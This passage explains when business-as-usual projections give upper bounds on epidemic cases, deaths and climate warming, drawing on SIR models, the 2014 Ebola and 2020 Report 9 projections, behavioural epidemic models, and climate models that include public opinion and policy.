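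The SIR model violates this condition because more infections make the susceptible share fall faster. A run with more infections early on has fewer susceptible people, and so fewer infections, later. The proof for total cases avoids this problem by expressing everything in terms of R, which can only go up.

Franco also measured duration. In a population that halves its contacts when 50% are ill, the peak is about 30% lower than in the run, but the time during which more than 2.5% of people are ill is about 30% longer. A hospital manager could use the run to put an upper limit on the beds needed on the worst day, but not on the weeks staff would be stretched.

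### When the response comes late

News of infections takes time to reach people, so they respond late. Alutto, Como and Fagnani (2021), in *On SIR epidemic models with feedback-controlled interactions and network effects*, proved that if the contact rate instead varies smoothly with current infections, infections either fall from the start or rise to a single peak and then fall. They also examined a government that imposes restrictions whenever infections pass a threshold and lifts them when infections drop below it. If the restrictions are strong enough to push infections back down, infections stay at the threshold until enough people have caught the disease, then decline.

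A delay changes this. *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks* (Weitz, Park and colleagues, 2020) models a population of ten million, with R0 = 3, in which people cut their contacts when daily deaths rise. Deaths settle on a plateau of about 70 a day while most people are still susceptible. But death follows infection by some weeks, so people are still going out when infections are high, and still staying at home after infections have fallen. Lengthening the average hospital stay before death from 7 days to 28 made deaths overshoot the plateau and swing around it, and the swings grew with the delay.

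Fear that wears off can do the same. *Coupled Contagion Dynamics of Fear and Disease* (Epstein, Parker and colleagues, 2008) models fear as spreading from person to person like a second infection. Frightened people stay at home, cases fall, and the same people come back out while the disease is still circulating, which starts a second wave. *Simulating nationwide coupled disease and fear spread in an agent-based model* applies the idea to a realistic artificial population and reports that several waves generally follow when broadcasters spread the fear and frightened people react strongly. Repeated waves are much rarer when fear spreads only through local contact.

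None of these waves pushes total cases above the ceiling, because the proof requires only that contacts never exceed their starting level, whenever people cut them. The proof still holds with the delay between infection and infectiousness that Weitz and colleagues include. In the SIR model, a late response doesn't push the peak above its ceiling either. Franco found that a 14-day delay in information raised the peak by 25% compared with an immediate response. The immediate response gives a peak of 16% in that simulation, so the delayed one gives about 20%, which is still under the run's peak of 23%.

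The projection is no longer an upper limit if contacts rise above their starting level. Suppose a strict lockdown stops nearly all infection, and when it ends people hold the weddings and family visits they had put off, which raises R0 from 2.5 to 3. If they kept this up, about 94% of people would eventually catch the disease, compared with 89% in the projection. A more contagious variant would cause the same problem, as would the arrival of winter if the projection assumed summer contact rates, even if people didn't choose to see each other more.

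### Deaths, reinfection and flight

A projection can be an upper bound on cases without being an upper bound on deaths. Suppose the disease kills 1% of those who catch it while hospitals have room, and 2% once they are full. A modeller who fixes the fatality rate at 1% projects that 89% of the population will catch the disease and 0.89% will die. In the mildly cautious population, 82% catch it. If half of them fall ill while the hospitals are full, the average fatality rate is 1.5% and about 1.2% of the population die, well above the projection even though fewer people caught the disease.

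The modeller can repair this by using 2% throughout, which gives a ceiling of about 1.8%. Including the effect of crowding in the run also works and usually gives a lower ceiling. By the inequality above, when any given share of people have recovered or died, the cautious population has no more people ill than the run had at the same share. Its hospitals are therefore no more crowded and its fatality rate is no higher, so the run with crowding included is again a ceiling on deaths.

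Fading immunity is harder to correct for. The SIR model assumes that nobody catches the disease twice, but Franco notes that models with reinfection can settle at a level where some people are always ill. If immunity lasted a year on average and people changed nothing, about 58% of the population would catch the disease every year indefinitely. Even in the most cautious population in the table, which holds infections near 0.14%, new infections each year would equal 5% of the population. Total infections would pass 89% of the population after about 18 years and keep rising.

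Fear of a disease can make people flee, although models usually assume that it makes them keep apart. When yellow fever arrived in Memphis in 1878, more than 25,000 people, almost half of the residents, left. As the disease spread through the South, the worst-hit cities were on the railway lines out of Memphis. Epstein and colleagues simulated such flight with 1,800 agents on a grid, each of whom responds to fear by ignoring it, hiding for a time, or moving some distance away.

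When all the agents ignored their fear, 99.9% caught the disease. When all of them hid, 27.8% did. When 90% hid and 10% fled, 64% caught it, compared with about a third when that 10% ignored their fear instead, so flight accounted for most of the increase. With flight, the disease also reached the far corner of the grid in 92% of runs, after an average of 340 time steps. Without flight, it seldom got there when most agents hid, and took about 600 time steps when it did.

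This did not break the ceiling on total cases, since 64% is well below 99.9%. But nearly everyone was infected in every run without a reaction, so flight could hardly have raised the total. The danger of breaking a bound is greater when the projection is for one place. For a town far from the outbreak, a business-as-usual run uses the usual number of visitors to project the earliest date of the first hundred cases. If refugees arrive, infectious contacts with outsiders rise above the starting rate, and the town can reach a hundred cases before that date.

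### A ceiling without a trajectory

The comparison argument needs a growth rule, and for many risks nobody has one. The method that Casman, Ha-Duong and Morgan defended against Greenland's criticism starts from a total that somebody has already counted. Ha-Duong, Casman and Morgan (2004) had first applied it, in *Bounding Poorly Characterized Risks*, to lung cancer in the United States, which killed about 159,000 Americans in 2000. They wanted to put an upper limit on the deaths from poorly understood causes, including diesel exhaust and arsenic.

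Ha-Duong and colleagues began with the causes that researchers understand best. They attributed 70% to 95% of the deaths to smoking, 2% to 21% to radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses, and 1% to 5% to asbestos. They estimated that a little over 1% would occur without any of these exposures. They then calculated that all other causes together could account for at most about 3% of the deaths, or some 4,700 a year, without exceeding the observed total. Two associations of air-quality officials had projected cancers from diesel exhaust that came to 1,787 a year, which is below this limit.

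The 3% ceiling depends on what the ranges mean. If smoking might cause as few as 70% of the deaths, and radon and asbestos might also be at the bottom of their ranges, subtraction leaves about 26% for everything else. Ha-Duong and colleagues get 3% because they treat the gap between 70% and 95% as deaths in which smoking may have combined with another cause, and radon and asbestos take up most of that overlap. Greenland cited their example and their interpretation of it as illustrations of how easy the method is to misuse. The criticism is fair insofar as a reader who sees "70% to 95%" will normally take it as ordinary uncertainty about smoking, and on that reading the ceiling is more than eight times too low.

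A bound of this kind holds regardless of how the deaths were spread over the years and how people responded to them, so it gives no dates. It also needs a total, which a catastrophe that has never happened does not have. Sometimes a physical limit can replace the total. No epidemic can make more than 100% of the population ill at once, and the coal in the ground limits how much CO2 people can emit by burning it, though estimates of how much coal people can mine have changed a great deal.

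### A sign table

You can judge a business-as-usual run by listing the feedback loops it leaves out and noting, for each one, the quantity you care about, whether the loop raises or lowers it, and how long the loop takes to act. A single loop may need several entries, because it can raise one quantity and lower another.

The direction depends on the number of steps in the chain of causes where more of one thing means less of the next. If the number is even, the end of the chain moves the same way as its beginning, and if it is odd, the end moves the opposite way. *Leveraging network structure in nonlinear control* gives the condition for trusting this procedure, known as Kamke's theorem. If all the paths between any two variables in a network have the same sign, raising one variable moves each of the others in the direction given by that sign at every later time. If the paths have different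 signs, the direction may change over time. For example, more contact between people means more infections now, but also fewer susceptible people and so fewer infections later. Conflicting paths do not prove that the direction will change. The paths from contact to total cases also conflict, but algebra is enough to determine the direction in that case.

| Missing loop | Quantity | Direction | Delay | With only this loop missing, the run is |
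|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dams fall, so the city limits water use | Water drawn | Lowers | Weeks | Too high |
| Infections rise, so people avoid contact | Total cases | Lowers | Days to weeks | Too high at every date |
| Infections rise, so people avoid contact | People ill at once | Lowers, later raises | Raises only after the run's peak | Too high up to its peak, too low late on |
| Hospitals fill, so more patients die | Deaths | Raises | Until the beds run out | Too low |
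| Immunity fades, so people catch the disease again | Total infections | Raises | Months or years | Too low once reinfection begins |
| People flee the outbreak | Cases in distant towns | Raises | Days | Too low for those towns |
| Warming damages the economy | Emissions | Probably lowers | Decades | Probably too high |

If the list of feedbacks is complete and every row for a quantity is marked "lowers", the run gives an upper bound on that quantity. Few people can be sure their list is complete, so it helps to look hardest for feedbacks that would raise the quantity.

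A single row marked "raises" means the projection is no longer guaranteed to be a ceiling, but the modeller may be able to restore the guarantee by including that feedback in the run or fixing it at its worst value, as with the crowded hospitals. If neither is possible, the projection may still be a ceiling for a limited time, because the feedback takes time to act. For example, if nobody loses immunity within a year of recovering, the SIR run is a ceiling on total infections for at least the first year of the epidemic.

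## Adding people's behaviour: epidemic projections

The gap between a real epidemic's total cases and the SIR model's ceiling depends on how people react to the epidemic. Two famous projections, for Ebola in 2014 and COVID-19 in 2020, left that reaction out, and several groups of modellers have since tried to add it.

### The Ebola projection of 2014

In the summer of 2014 Ebola was spreading through Guinea, Sierra Leone and Liberia, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) wanted to know how bad it could get. That September Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, in *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, used a spreadsheet model to project cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone. They assumed that patients were infectious for six days and that each infected 0.3 people a day at home with no effective isolation, 0.03 at home with precautions, including safe burial,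 and 0.02 in a treatment unit.

In late August about 82% of Liberian patients had no effective isolation, so on these figures the average patient infected about 1.5 others and the epidemic grew. If 70% of patients were in treatment units or at home with precautions, the average patient would infect about 0.65 others, and the epidemic would shrink about as fast as it had been growing.

The projection that made headlines kept the August shares unchanged. Reported cases would then double about every 20 days, reaching 8,000 by 30 September and 550,000 by 20 January 2015. Meltzer and colleagues also estimated that there were 2.5 real cases for every reported one, by comparing the number of beds patients should have been filling with experts' estimates of the number in use. This raised the January figure to 1.4 million. The projection was for an epidemic "without additional interventions or changes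 in community behavior". Meltzer and colleagues added that it might be better to limit such projections to about three months, although theirs ran for nearly five. They also said that the aid governments had just promised made the higher figures very unlikely.

The projection was close after one month. Columbia Journalism Review gives 7,178 infections on 30 September. By mid-January about 21,000 cases had been reported, according to AP's *CDC's top modeler makes estimates and courts controversy*. AP said the projection was 65 times too high, but that figure compares all projected cases, including unreported ones, with reported cases only. If only reported cases are counted on both sides, the projection was about 26 times too high. The epidemic ended in 2016 with roughly 28,600 reported cases.

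The overshoot came entirely from Liberia. CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015) compared the agency's projections for 27 December with the reported counts. The agency had projected 226,000 cases for Liberia, which reported 8,012, and 7,600 for Sierra Leone, which reported 9,409. What many people took for a worst case was therefore too low for Sierra Leone.

One reason is that the modelled epidemic grew too slowly in Sierra Leone from the start, and by mid-September it was 7.6% below the reported count. Better counting may also have contributed. By December, officials in the field thought that Sierra Leone had 2 real cases for every reported one, instead of 2.5. Applying 2.5 to the projection and 2 to the outcome gives 19,000 and 18,800 real cases. A do-nothing projection is an upper bound only if its starting growth rate is high enough, and that rate is easy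 to get wrong from a few weeks of poor data.

CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2015) attributed the fall in Ebola cases in Liberia largely to treatment units, home isolation and safe burial. But weekly cases there peaked at about 600 in mid-September 2014, before Meltzer and colleagues had published their projection and while foreign governments were still announcing their aid. The epidemic must have turned in good part because of what Liberians, and the health workers already there, were doing by then.

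Chretien and colleagues, in *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*, reviewed 66 modelling studies and found that most forecasts also predicted many more cases than occurred. Chowell and colleagues (2017) attributed this partly to models that ignored how people react, and partly to the clustered way Ebola spreads. Ebola passes mainly to people who nurse the sick or bury the dead, and a chain of infection within a family soon runs out of relatives to infect. A model in which anyone can infect anyone leaves out this limit, so it can overestimate cases even if nobody changes their behaviour.

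Meltzer has defended the projection. Officials had asked how bad the epidemic could get if nobody did more, and how much extra help would change that, and the publication that contained it answered both questions. Popular Science's *Why The Ebola Epidemic Is (So Far) Less Devastating Than Scientists Predicted* quotes him as saying of the projection, "we very much hoped that we would be wrong". In *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response*, Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues (2016) wrote that the projection had helped to persuade US officials to recommend a rapid increase in aid. By March 2015, ten countries had given about $2.2 billion. In *Ebola*, a letter to *Nature*, Rivers (2014) argued that case counts below the baseline were an early sign that the response was working.

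Peter Piot, one of the discoverers of the Ebola virus, called the 1.4 million figure "not a useful estimate" within days of its release, in LSHTM's *Expert reaction to Centers for Disease Control (CDC) estimate* (2014). The epidemiologist Aaron King told AP that people lose confidence in public health when dire predictions fail. The defence holds for the January total, because Meltzer and colleagues stated their condition and it was not met. It doesn't cover Sierra Leone, where cases passed the projection even though the response grew.

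### Report 9

On 16 March 2020 a team at Imperial College London published its ninth report on COVID-19, *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), which became known as Report 9. The team simulated the populations of Great Britain and the United States person by person, placing each in a household, a neighbourhood and, where relevant, a school or workplace. They set R0 at 2.4 and assumed that 0.9% of infected people would die.

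In the do-nothing run, 81% of people caught the disease, about 510,000 died in Great Britain and 2.2 million died in the US. The simple SIR model gives 88% infected for the same R0. The simulation's figure is probably lower because simulated people mostly infect those they live and work with, and soon few of those are left to infect.

Ferguson and colleagues said these figures applied in the "(unlikely) absence of any control measures or spontaneous changes in individual behaviour". Earlier in the report, they called it "highly likely" that people would change their behaviour significantly even if governments ordered nothing. So they did not expect the projection to come true under any policy, including doing nothing.

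The projection was not quite an upper limit on deaths either. Ferguson and colleagues projected that demand for intensive care would peak at more than 30 times the supply, but they left out the extra deaths this would cause. Their projected total for Britain rose from 410,000 to 550,000 deaths as the assumed R0 rose from 2.0 to 2.6, and other researchers later varied many more of the code's inputs.

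Newspapers and politicians mostly passed on the totals. The World Economic Forum's *3 charts that helped change coronavirus policy in the UK and US* (2020) puts the do-nothing chart first and labels it a worst case. Ten days later Ferguson said that UK deaths were unlikely to exceed 20,000 with the restrictions then in force, and some commentators took this as a retreat from 510,000. Truth or Fiction (2020), a fact-checking site, pointed out that by then Ferguson had concluded the virus was spreading faster than the report assumed, and saw more reason for strict distancing. Report 9 itself contains figures close to 20,000. With all four of its main measures in place and R0 at 2.4, it projects between 8,700 and 39,000 British deaths over two years, depending on how early the government acts.

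The first wave killed more than 40,000 people in the UK, so the lower figure proved too optimistic. By 2023 COVID-19 had killed over 200,000 people in the UK and over a million in the US. Those totals are well below the do-nothing figures, but they come from several years that included lockdowns, vaccines and more contagious variants, so we cannot tell from them whether 510,000 was right for the conditions Ferguson and colleagues described.

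### Distancing without orders

There is good evidence that people react before anyone tells them to. Goolsbee and Syverson (2020), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, compared visits to similar American businesses in the same commuting area, some under a shelter-in-place order and some not. Visits fell by 60 percentage points, and the orders explained only 7 of those points. The fall began before the orders and closely followed the number of COVID-19 deaths in the county. Customers also moved from busy shops to quieter ones in the same trade, as they would if they were avoiding infection. Lifting the orders raised visits by a similarly modest amount.

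Phone records also show people staying at home before they were ordered to. *Mobile device location data reveal human mobility response to state-level stay-at-home orders* reports that the share of people staying at home in the District of Columbia rose from 27% to 54% over two weeks in mid-March 2020, before the local order. In 8 of the 43 states that issued such orders, the largest drop in movement came before the order. British surveys used in *A Behavioural SIR Model*, by Di Guilmi, Galanis and Baskozos, show people avoiding public places and workplaces before the government imposed measures on 23 March.

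Japan's government could only ask people to stay home, not order them to. *Japan's voluntary lockdown* reports that declaring a state of emergency cut outings by 8.5%, close to the 7.6% fall in shop visits that other researchers attributed to American lockdowns. Most of the fall in movement in both countries had causes other than these government measures.

Governments still had some part in this, because people learned about the danger partly from official announcements. The news of a lockdown in one county can also frighten people in the next, and comparing the two counties would miss that effect. The 7 points are therefore better read as the effect of being on the side of the boundary with a lockdown order than as everything that governments achieved. *Economics and economists during the COVID-19 pandemic* makes the related point that few people would have locked themselves down completely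 without an order, though many would have kept their distance. Visits to shops are also only a rough guide to infectious contact, much of which happens at home.

### Building the reaction into the model

To let people react, a modeller replaces the fixed contact rate β in the SIR model with a rate b that the model recalculates every day. One common method takes four steps.

1. Work out deaths. If a share f of infected people die, and death comes τ days after infection, then

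deaths today, D = f × (new infections τ days ago)

2. Let the public's sense of danger, P, follow deaths with a delay. If people take about T days to notice and change their habits,

dP/dt = (D − P)/T

3. Make contacts fall as P rises, where a is the public's responsiveness:

b = β/(1 + aP)

4. Add fatigue by letting a shrink as the epidemic drags on.

Suppose that R0 is 2.5 and that people divide their contacts by 1 + P, where P is the number of deaths they perceive each day per million people. One perceived death a day per million then halves contacts. Infections level off when each infected person infects one other. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, this happens when 2.5/(1 + P) equals 1, so deaths settle at about 1.5 a day per million, or a little over 500 per million in a year. If 0.9% of infected people die, the same model without any change in behaviour gives about 8,000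 deaths per million, and the epidemic is over within months.

Contacts on this plateau are 40% of normal whatever the value of a, and only the number of deaths there changes with a. A population half as responsive needs twice as many deaths to cut its contacts by the same amount. Fatigue works the same way in the model. A study of mobility during the pandemic gives its finding in its title, *Lockdowns lose one third of their impact on mobility in a month*. If responsiveness to deaths faded at that rate, the plateau would be more than three times as high after three months.

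The delay matters most at the beginning. If infections double every five days and people react to deaths, which come 20 days after infection, infections have grown sixteenfold by the time those deaths occur. People therefore become cautious late, which sets off the swings that Weitz and colleagues found.

Di Guilmi and colleagues model people's reaction to an epidemic as individual decisions. Each person weighs the day's new cases against what they would miss by keeping away from others, which is less when restrictions have closed everything. In the simulations, harsher measures never made up for acting late. The researchers also warn against forecasting from past trends alone, because people who relax when infections fall can cause another rise.

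### How models with a reaction performed

Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan (2022), in *A missing behavioural feedback in COVID-19 models*, examined more than 60 models that had supplied forecasts to CDC's COVID-19 forecast hub and found that only one calculated people's reaction to risk inside the model. In a separate comparison published the same year, they added this feedback to a standard epidemic model that groups people as susceptible, infected but not yet infectious, infectious, or recovered. The model left out vaccines, variants, age, travel and hospitals, and used only data on cases and deaths. Its death forecasts for US states up to April 2021 still ranked among the best in the hub and were more accurate than the hub's combined forecast.

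They also argue that the loop explains why the effective reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects, stayed near 1 everywhere. Its average up to May 2022 was 0.97, and in 140 countries the average was between 0.9 and 1.1. On its own, this is weaker evidence than it looks, because no long epidemic can have an average far above 1. With 6.5 days between one infection and the next, an average of 1.1 would multiply infections more than 40,000-fold in two years. Even in the do-nothing run, the number starts well above 1 and ends well below it. The behavioural explanation is better supported by the fact that the number fell to 1 while most people were still susceptible.

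The plateau also implies that countries with similar values of R0 had to cut contacts by similar amounts, and so had similar economic costs. But they differed widely in how many deaths it took before they made those cuts. Rahmandad and colleagues estimate that this responsiveness varied a hundredfold between communities, and conclude that the more responsive ones avoided many deaths at little extra economic cost. Some of that variation may come from how completely countries count their dead, because a country that misses most deaths will look more responsive than it is.

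Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani (2025), in *Comparative evaluation of behavioral epidemic models using COVID-19 data*, tested three ways of representing behaviour on the first wave in Bogotá, Chicago, Jakarta, London, Madrid, New York, Rio de Janeiro, Santiago and the South African province of Gauteng. The first model uses Google's movement data. If movement falls by 40%, the model cuts contacts to 0.6 × 0.6, or 36% of normal, because two people can meet only if both are out. The second moves susceptible people into a cautious group as reported deaths rise, and lets them move back. The third uses a formula like the one above, but adds a term for all deaths so far, so that past deaths keep people cautious.

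Gozzi and colleagues fitted each model to weekly deaths up to a given date, forecast the next four weeks, and repeated the process week by week. They scored the forecasts against the simple rule that next week's deaths will equal the latest figure.

| Model | Median error score (simple rule = 1) | Share of forecasts that beat the simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| Movement data | 0.67 | 60% |
| Cautious group | 0.64 | Nearly 70% |
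| Formula with memory | 0.83 | 58% |

The movement-data model had the best median score in six of the nine places, although in three of those the cautious-group model was statistically about as good. The cautious-group model was clearly better in Bogotá, Gauteng and Madrid. In Bogotá and Gauteng, movement fell early because of the worldwide alarm, but deaths rose anyway, which made the movement-data model less accurate.

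The choice of model also changed the estimate of R0. For Santiago, the movement-data model gave 4.2 and the other two gave about 1.8 from the same death data. In the simple SIR model, an R0 of 4.2 means that 98% of people eventually catch the disease if nobody reacts, and 1.8 means about 73%. A modeller who leaves behaviour out of the do-nothing run still has to assume how people behaved to estimate R0, unless the data come from before anyone reacted.

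Forecasting a second wave from the first is a harder test. Frimpong and Bauch (2026), in *Pandemic waves as the outcome of coupled behaviour and disease dynamics*, fitted two models to the spring 2020 wave in 13 European countries and then ran them through the autumn. One was a seasonal SIR model. The other added people who start or stop taking precautions in response to case numbers, the burden of precautions and what others around them do.

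The plain model fitted the spring wave better than the behavioural model in nine of the countries, but did much worse in the autumn. On average, daily reported cases in the real second wave peaked at 0.06% of the population. The plain model gave 0.83%, about 14 times the real figure, and the behavioural model gave 0.15%, about two and a half times the real figure. The plain model's peak came 25 days early on average, and the behavioural model's came 5 days late.

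The averages make the behavioural model look more accurate than it was. It came within a week of the real peak in only three countries, the same number as the plain model, and its uncertainty ranges were very wide. It failed to reproduce people's behaviour in Belarus and Finland, where it had nobody taking precautions. It also had an advantage, because Frimpong and Bauch fitted it to an index of how strict government measures were as well as to case counts. The results are good evidence that the plain model overshoots mostly because it leaves out people's reactions, but they give little reason to trust the behavioural model's date for a peak.

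### Behaviour that changes over time

One objection to models like these is that people's responsiveness is not constant. Proverbio, Tessarin and Giordano (2024), in *Data informed epidemiological-behavioural modelling*, compared Facebook surveys of mask wearing in Italy, Germany and the UK between May 2021 and June 2022 with official rules and case numbers. Mask wearing followed the rules closely at first. It moved with cases only after governments had lifted the strictest rules, and there were signs of fatigue. They suspect that rules were the main driver early on, and they recommend letting the behavioural parameters change with the phase of the pandemic.

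So a model fitted in April may be wrong by October. Holding responsiveness fixed is itself a business-as-usual assumption, though a milder one than holding contacts fixed. Models that infer behaviour from deaths can also misattribute the effects of a new variant or a change in reporting to a change in behaviour, as Gozzi and colleagues acknowledge.

The ceiling on total cases still holds for any reaction that keeps contacts at or below their starting level. To produce a range, modellers can run the model with several rates of fatigue and several levels of responsiveness, from none to the strongest that seems believable. If they need a single forecast, they have to keep re-estimating responsiveness as data arrive.

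The movement-data model did about as well as models with the feedback loop, so the loop may not be worth adding for forecasts of a few weeks. But future movement can't be measured, so Gozzi and colleagues had to assume that it would stay at its latest level throughout each forecast. That is often nearly true over four weeks, but over the months between a first wave and a second it would amount to another do-nothing run, with behaviour fixed as it was on the last day of data.

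### Which question a do-nothing run answers

The do-nothing runs in the Ebola projection and Report 9 estimated how large an epidemic each disease could cause if nothing slowed it down. Defenders of the two projections are right that neither run was a forecast. Such estimates are useful to a government in the first weeks, when nobody can say how people will respond.

But governments also used these runs to judge what action would achieve, and the runs are the wrong baseline for that. A government deciding whether to order a lockdown needs to compare it with what people would do without the order. In the example above, people who react without any orders suffer about 500 deaths per million in the first year. An order that stopped every death would save 500 lives per million that year, but a comparison with the do-nothing run would put the figure at 8,000. The order could still save far more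 than 500 over a longer period if a vaccine is a long way off, because deaths in the reacting population would keep accumulating for years, towards a total of about 5,400 per million.

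## Adding public opinion and policy: climate projections

People react more slowly to climate change than to an epidemic. In an epidemic, they hear about deaths within weeks and can stay at home the next day. But most emissions come from power stations, factories and buildings that no single person controls, so worry has to turn into public opinion, and opinion into law, before emissions fall much. The standard climate scenarios leave this process out, because their designers choose the policies at the start. Several groups have tried to build models in which the projected danger changes policy.

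### From extreme weather to emissions

The Climate Social Model, published in 2018, combines a simple climate model called C-ROADS with the theory of planned behaviour. Psychologists use the theory to predict what people will do from their attitude to an action, how common or approved they think it is (the perceived social norm), and how easy they think it would be (perceived behavioural control). Each simulated year has five steps.

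1. C-ROADS supplies the average global temperature, and the model draws a random number of extreme events, with more on average in a warmer world.
2. People notice these events only if there are more of them than in recent years.
3. The events they notice enter a shared memory, which loses a fixed fraction of its contents each year.
4. The events in memory determine how dangerous climate change seems. Together with people's belief that their own choices matter, this sets their attitude.
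5. Attitude combines with the norm, and perceived control limits how far people act on the result. Emissions rise or fall by up to 5%, and C-ROADS calculates the next temperature.

Nobody has measured most of these quantities for the whole world, so the modellers ran 766,656 combinations of settings. They also varied how people respond to extra events. In one version people react strongly to the first few and little to later ones, in another they hardly react until events become frequent, and in a third each extra event adds the same amount to their response.

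Without the behavioural loop, C-ROADS projects 4.9 °C of warming by 2100. With it, the runs end between 3.4 °C and 6.2 °C, so the business-as-usual run is not an upper bound. Adding behaviour widened the range of projections but left the average of all the runs at 4.9 °C.

### Why weak norms raise emissions

The norm in the model runs from 0 to 1. Below 0.5, people think that those around them approve of high emissions, which pushes them to emit more. Emissions can still fall when the norm is only slightly below 0.5, because warming brings more extreme events and people's worry outweighs the weak social pressure. When the norm is well below 0.5, the social pressure outweighs the worry and emissions rise.

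Perceived control determines how much the norm matters. If people feel unable to change anything, warming stays near 4.9 °C whatever their neighbours think. The hottest and coolest groups of runs both had fairly high control, lasting changes in emissions and a strong response to the first few extra events. Average warming was 5.7 °C where the norm was below 0.35 and 3.8 °C where it was 0.55 or more.

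Only lasting changes made much difference. In some runs, people adjusted their thermostats or drove less, and the model recalculated the effect from scratch every year. Those runs all ended between 4.8 °C and 5.0 °C. In the other runs, people insulated their homes, bought hybrid cars or supported new regulations, and the model added each year's change to the earlier ones.

Suppose a country emits 100 units a year for 80 years. If its people save one unit a year through habits they have to keep up, they save 80 units in total. If they instead make a new one-unit cut every year and each cut lasts, annual emissions fall to 20 by the end and the total saving is 3,240 units, about 40 times as much. Lasting increases add up the same way, which is why the hottest runs also involve lasting changes.

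The results above 4.9 °C deserve less weight than those below. The baseline is already about as warm as RCP8.5, which critics think assumes an implausible amount of coal use, and people would have to burn even more to exceed it. The modellers also weighted every combination of settings equally, so the number of runs above the baseline doesn't measure how likely that much warming is.

### A government inside the model

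The Climate Social Model has no separate government. *Determinants of emissions pathways in the coupled climate–social system* (Moore, Lacasse and colleagues, 2022) adds one, in a model with eight feedback loops. The model divides the public into supporters of climate policy, opponents and neutral people, and represents policy as a single effective carbon price. The balance of opinion moves the price each year. A higher price cuts emissions below a no-policy baseline that gives 3.9 °C of warming by the end of the century.

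| Loop | How it works | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity | People drift towards the opinions of those around them | Reinforcing |
| Perceived warming | Unusual heat persuades people to support policy, which slows warming | Balancing |
| Leading by example | Supporters who change their own habits become more persuasive | Reinforcing |
| Law as a signal | A new law makes the view behind it seem normal | Reinforcing |
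| Political interests | A policy creates groups that lobby for more of it, or provokes groups that lobby against it | Either |
| Spread of habits | Low-carbon habits become cheaper and more normal as more people adopt them | Reinforcing |
| Learning by doing | Clean technology gets cheaper as companies install more of it | Reinforcing |
| Climate damage | Warming changes how much the economy emits | Mostly balancing |

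Status quo bias is the tendency of political institutions to leave things as they are. In the model, a higher bias means one side needs a bigger majority to move the carbon price, and the price then moves more slowly. The bias applies equally to raising and cutting the price.

For example, suppose the price moves only when one side leads the other by more than 20 percentage points. With 45% of people in favour and 30% against, the lead is 15 points and the price does not change. If support rises to 52% and opposition falls to 28%, the lead is 24 points and the price starts to rise.

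The political-interest feedback changes how large a lead in public support the government requires before it raises the price. If a new industry lobbies to protect the policy, as the wind industry did in Texas, the required lead might fall to 10 points, and the price would keep rising even if the lead fell to 15. If the policy provokes coal companies into lobbying against it, the required lead might rise to 30 points, and the price would stall. A business-as-usual run with current policies is the extreme case, in which no majority is large enough to change policy.

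### Thresholds

Feedback loops that work together can produce thresholds. Solar panels get cheaper only if companies install them, and in Moore and colleagues' model, companies start installing them only if there is climate policy. If too few people support climate policy at first, the carbon price never rises and clean technology never gets cheaper, however quickly its cost would have fallen with use. Above a threshold level of support, emissions fall, and more support makes them fall faster. A stronger status quo bias raises the threshold.

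Personal habits can also matter, mainly by persuading other people rather than by saving emissions. The COVID-19 lockdowns temporarily cut global CO2 emissions by only 9% to 17%, and emissions in the baseline almost double by 2100. But if supporters who change their own habits become much more persuasive, they can win over enough people to set off the policy and technology loops, and emissions reach zero by 2100. If their example persuades nobody, no amount of personal effort has this effect. Moore and colleagues chose the settings in these experiments to show thresholds. When they fitted the model to data, they found that the conditions that make personal habits decisive were uncommon.

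### Five clusters of futures

Moore and colleagues fitted the model in two steps. They first ran the opinion and policy parts 20,000 times and gave more weight to settings that came close to the record of nine rich countries between 2013 and 2020. The record included average carbon prices and surveys of how serious a threat people thought climate change was. They then used an estimate that Sweden's carbon price had reduced its emissions by 12.5% in 2005 to narrow the range of possible effects of a carbon price on emissions. These steps constrained 11 of the 22 quantities they varied. They drew the other 11 mostly from wide ranges in which every value was equally likely.

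They then ran the model 100,000 times from 2020 to 2100 and sorted the results into five clusters.

| Cluster | Share of runs | Warming, 2091–2100 | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal path | 48% | 2.3 °C | Emissions peak in the 2030s and reach zero by 2080 |
| Aggressive action | 28% | 1.8 °C | Support spreads fast and emissions reach zero by 2060 |
| Technical challenges | 18% | 3.0 °C | Policy follows the modal path, but clean technology stays expensive |
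| Delayed recognition | 4% | 3.1 °C | Opinion and governments are slow, and emissions peak around 2050 |
| Little and late | 2% | 3.6 °C | A divided public and unresponsive governments delay policy until after 2080 |

The modal path and the technical-challenges cluster have the same carbon prices, but their temperatures differ by 0.7 °C, so modelling politics well would not be enough to project warming. The temperatures are for the average emissions path in each cluster, so individual runs can fall outside the range of 1.8 °C to 3.6 °C. About 98% of runs ended more than half a degree below the baseline.

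The modal path is also cooler than the 2.9 °C of the new Medium scenario, in which governments keep their 2025 policies and add none. The two projections use different models and start years, but part of the gap probably comes from the future tightening of policy that Medium excludes.

### Regions and committed minorities

Moore and colleagues let policy in rich countries lead and the rest of the world follow after a delay. Punnavajhala, Lenton and colleagues (2025), in *Implications of regional variations in climate change vulnerability and mitigation behaviour*, instead simulate five regions. In each, the share of people who support cutting emissions, x, changes according to

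dx/dt = κx(1 − x)[−(extra cost of clean energy) + (cost of climate damage) + δ(2x − 1)]

Here κ is how quickly people learn from one another and δ is the strength of social norms. When fewer than half of people support action, the last term is negative, so norms reduce support.

Suppose clean energy is already cheaper, so the first two terms add up to 0.1, and δ is 0.5. Support then grows only if x is above 0.4. If nothing else changes, a region that starts at 45% support moves towards full support, while one that starts at 35% moves towards none, even though cutting emissions would benefit both.

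The regions affect one another only through the temperature, so some can leave it to others to act. Punnavajhala and colleagues compared three speeds of learning while keeping norms equally strong. Warming peaked at about 2.8 °C with slow learning, at 2.5 °C with moderate learning, and at almost 3.1 °C with fast learning. In the fast case, Asia, Latin America, Africa and the Middle East acted before 2030 and held the temperature down. This weakened the balancing loop, because the rich countries then felt less pressure and waited until after 2080.

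*Tipping to Climate Action* (Wyse, Foxall and Tyson, 2025) models a population in which a committed minority always argues for climate action and everyone else repeats whichever opinion they heard most often in their last 25 conversations. If the minority is smaller than about 31% of the population, most people stay opposed to action. Above that share, everyone comes to support action and continues to support it.

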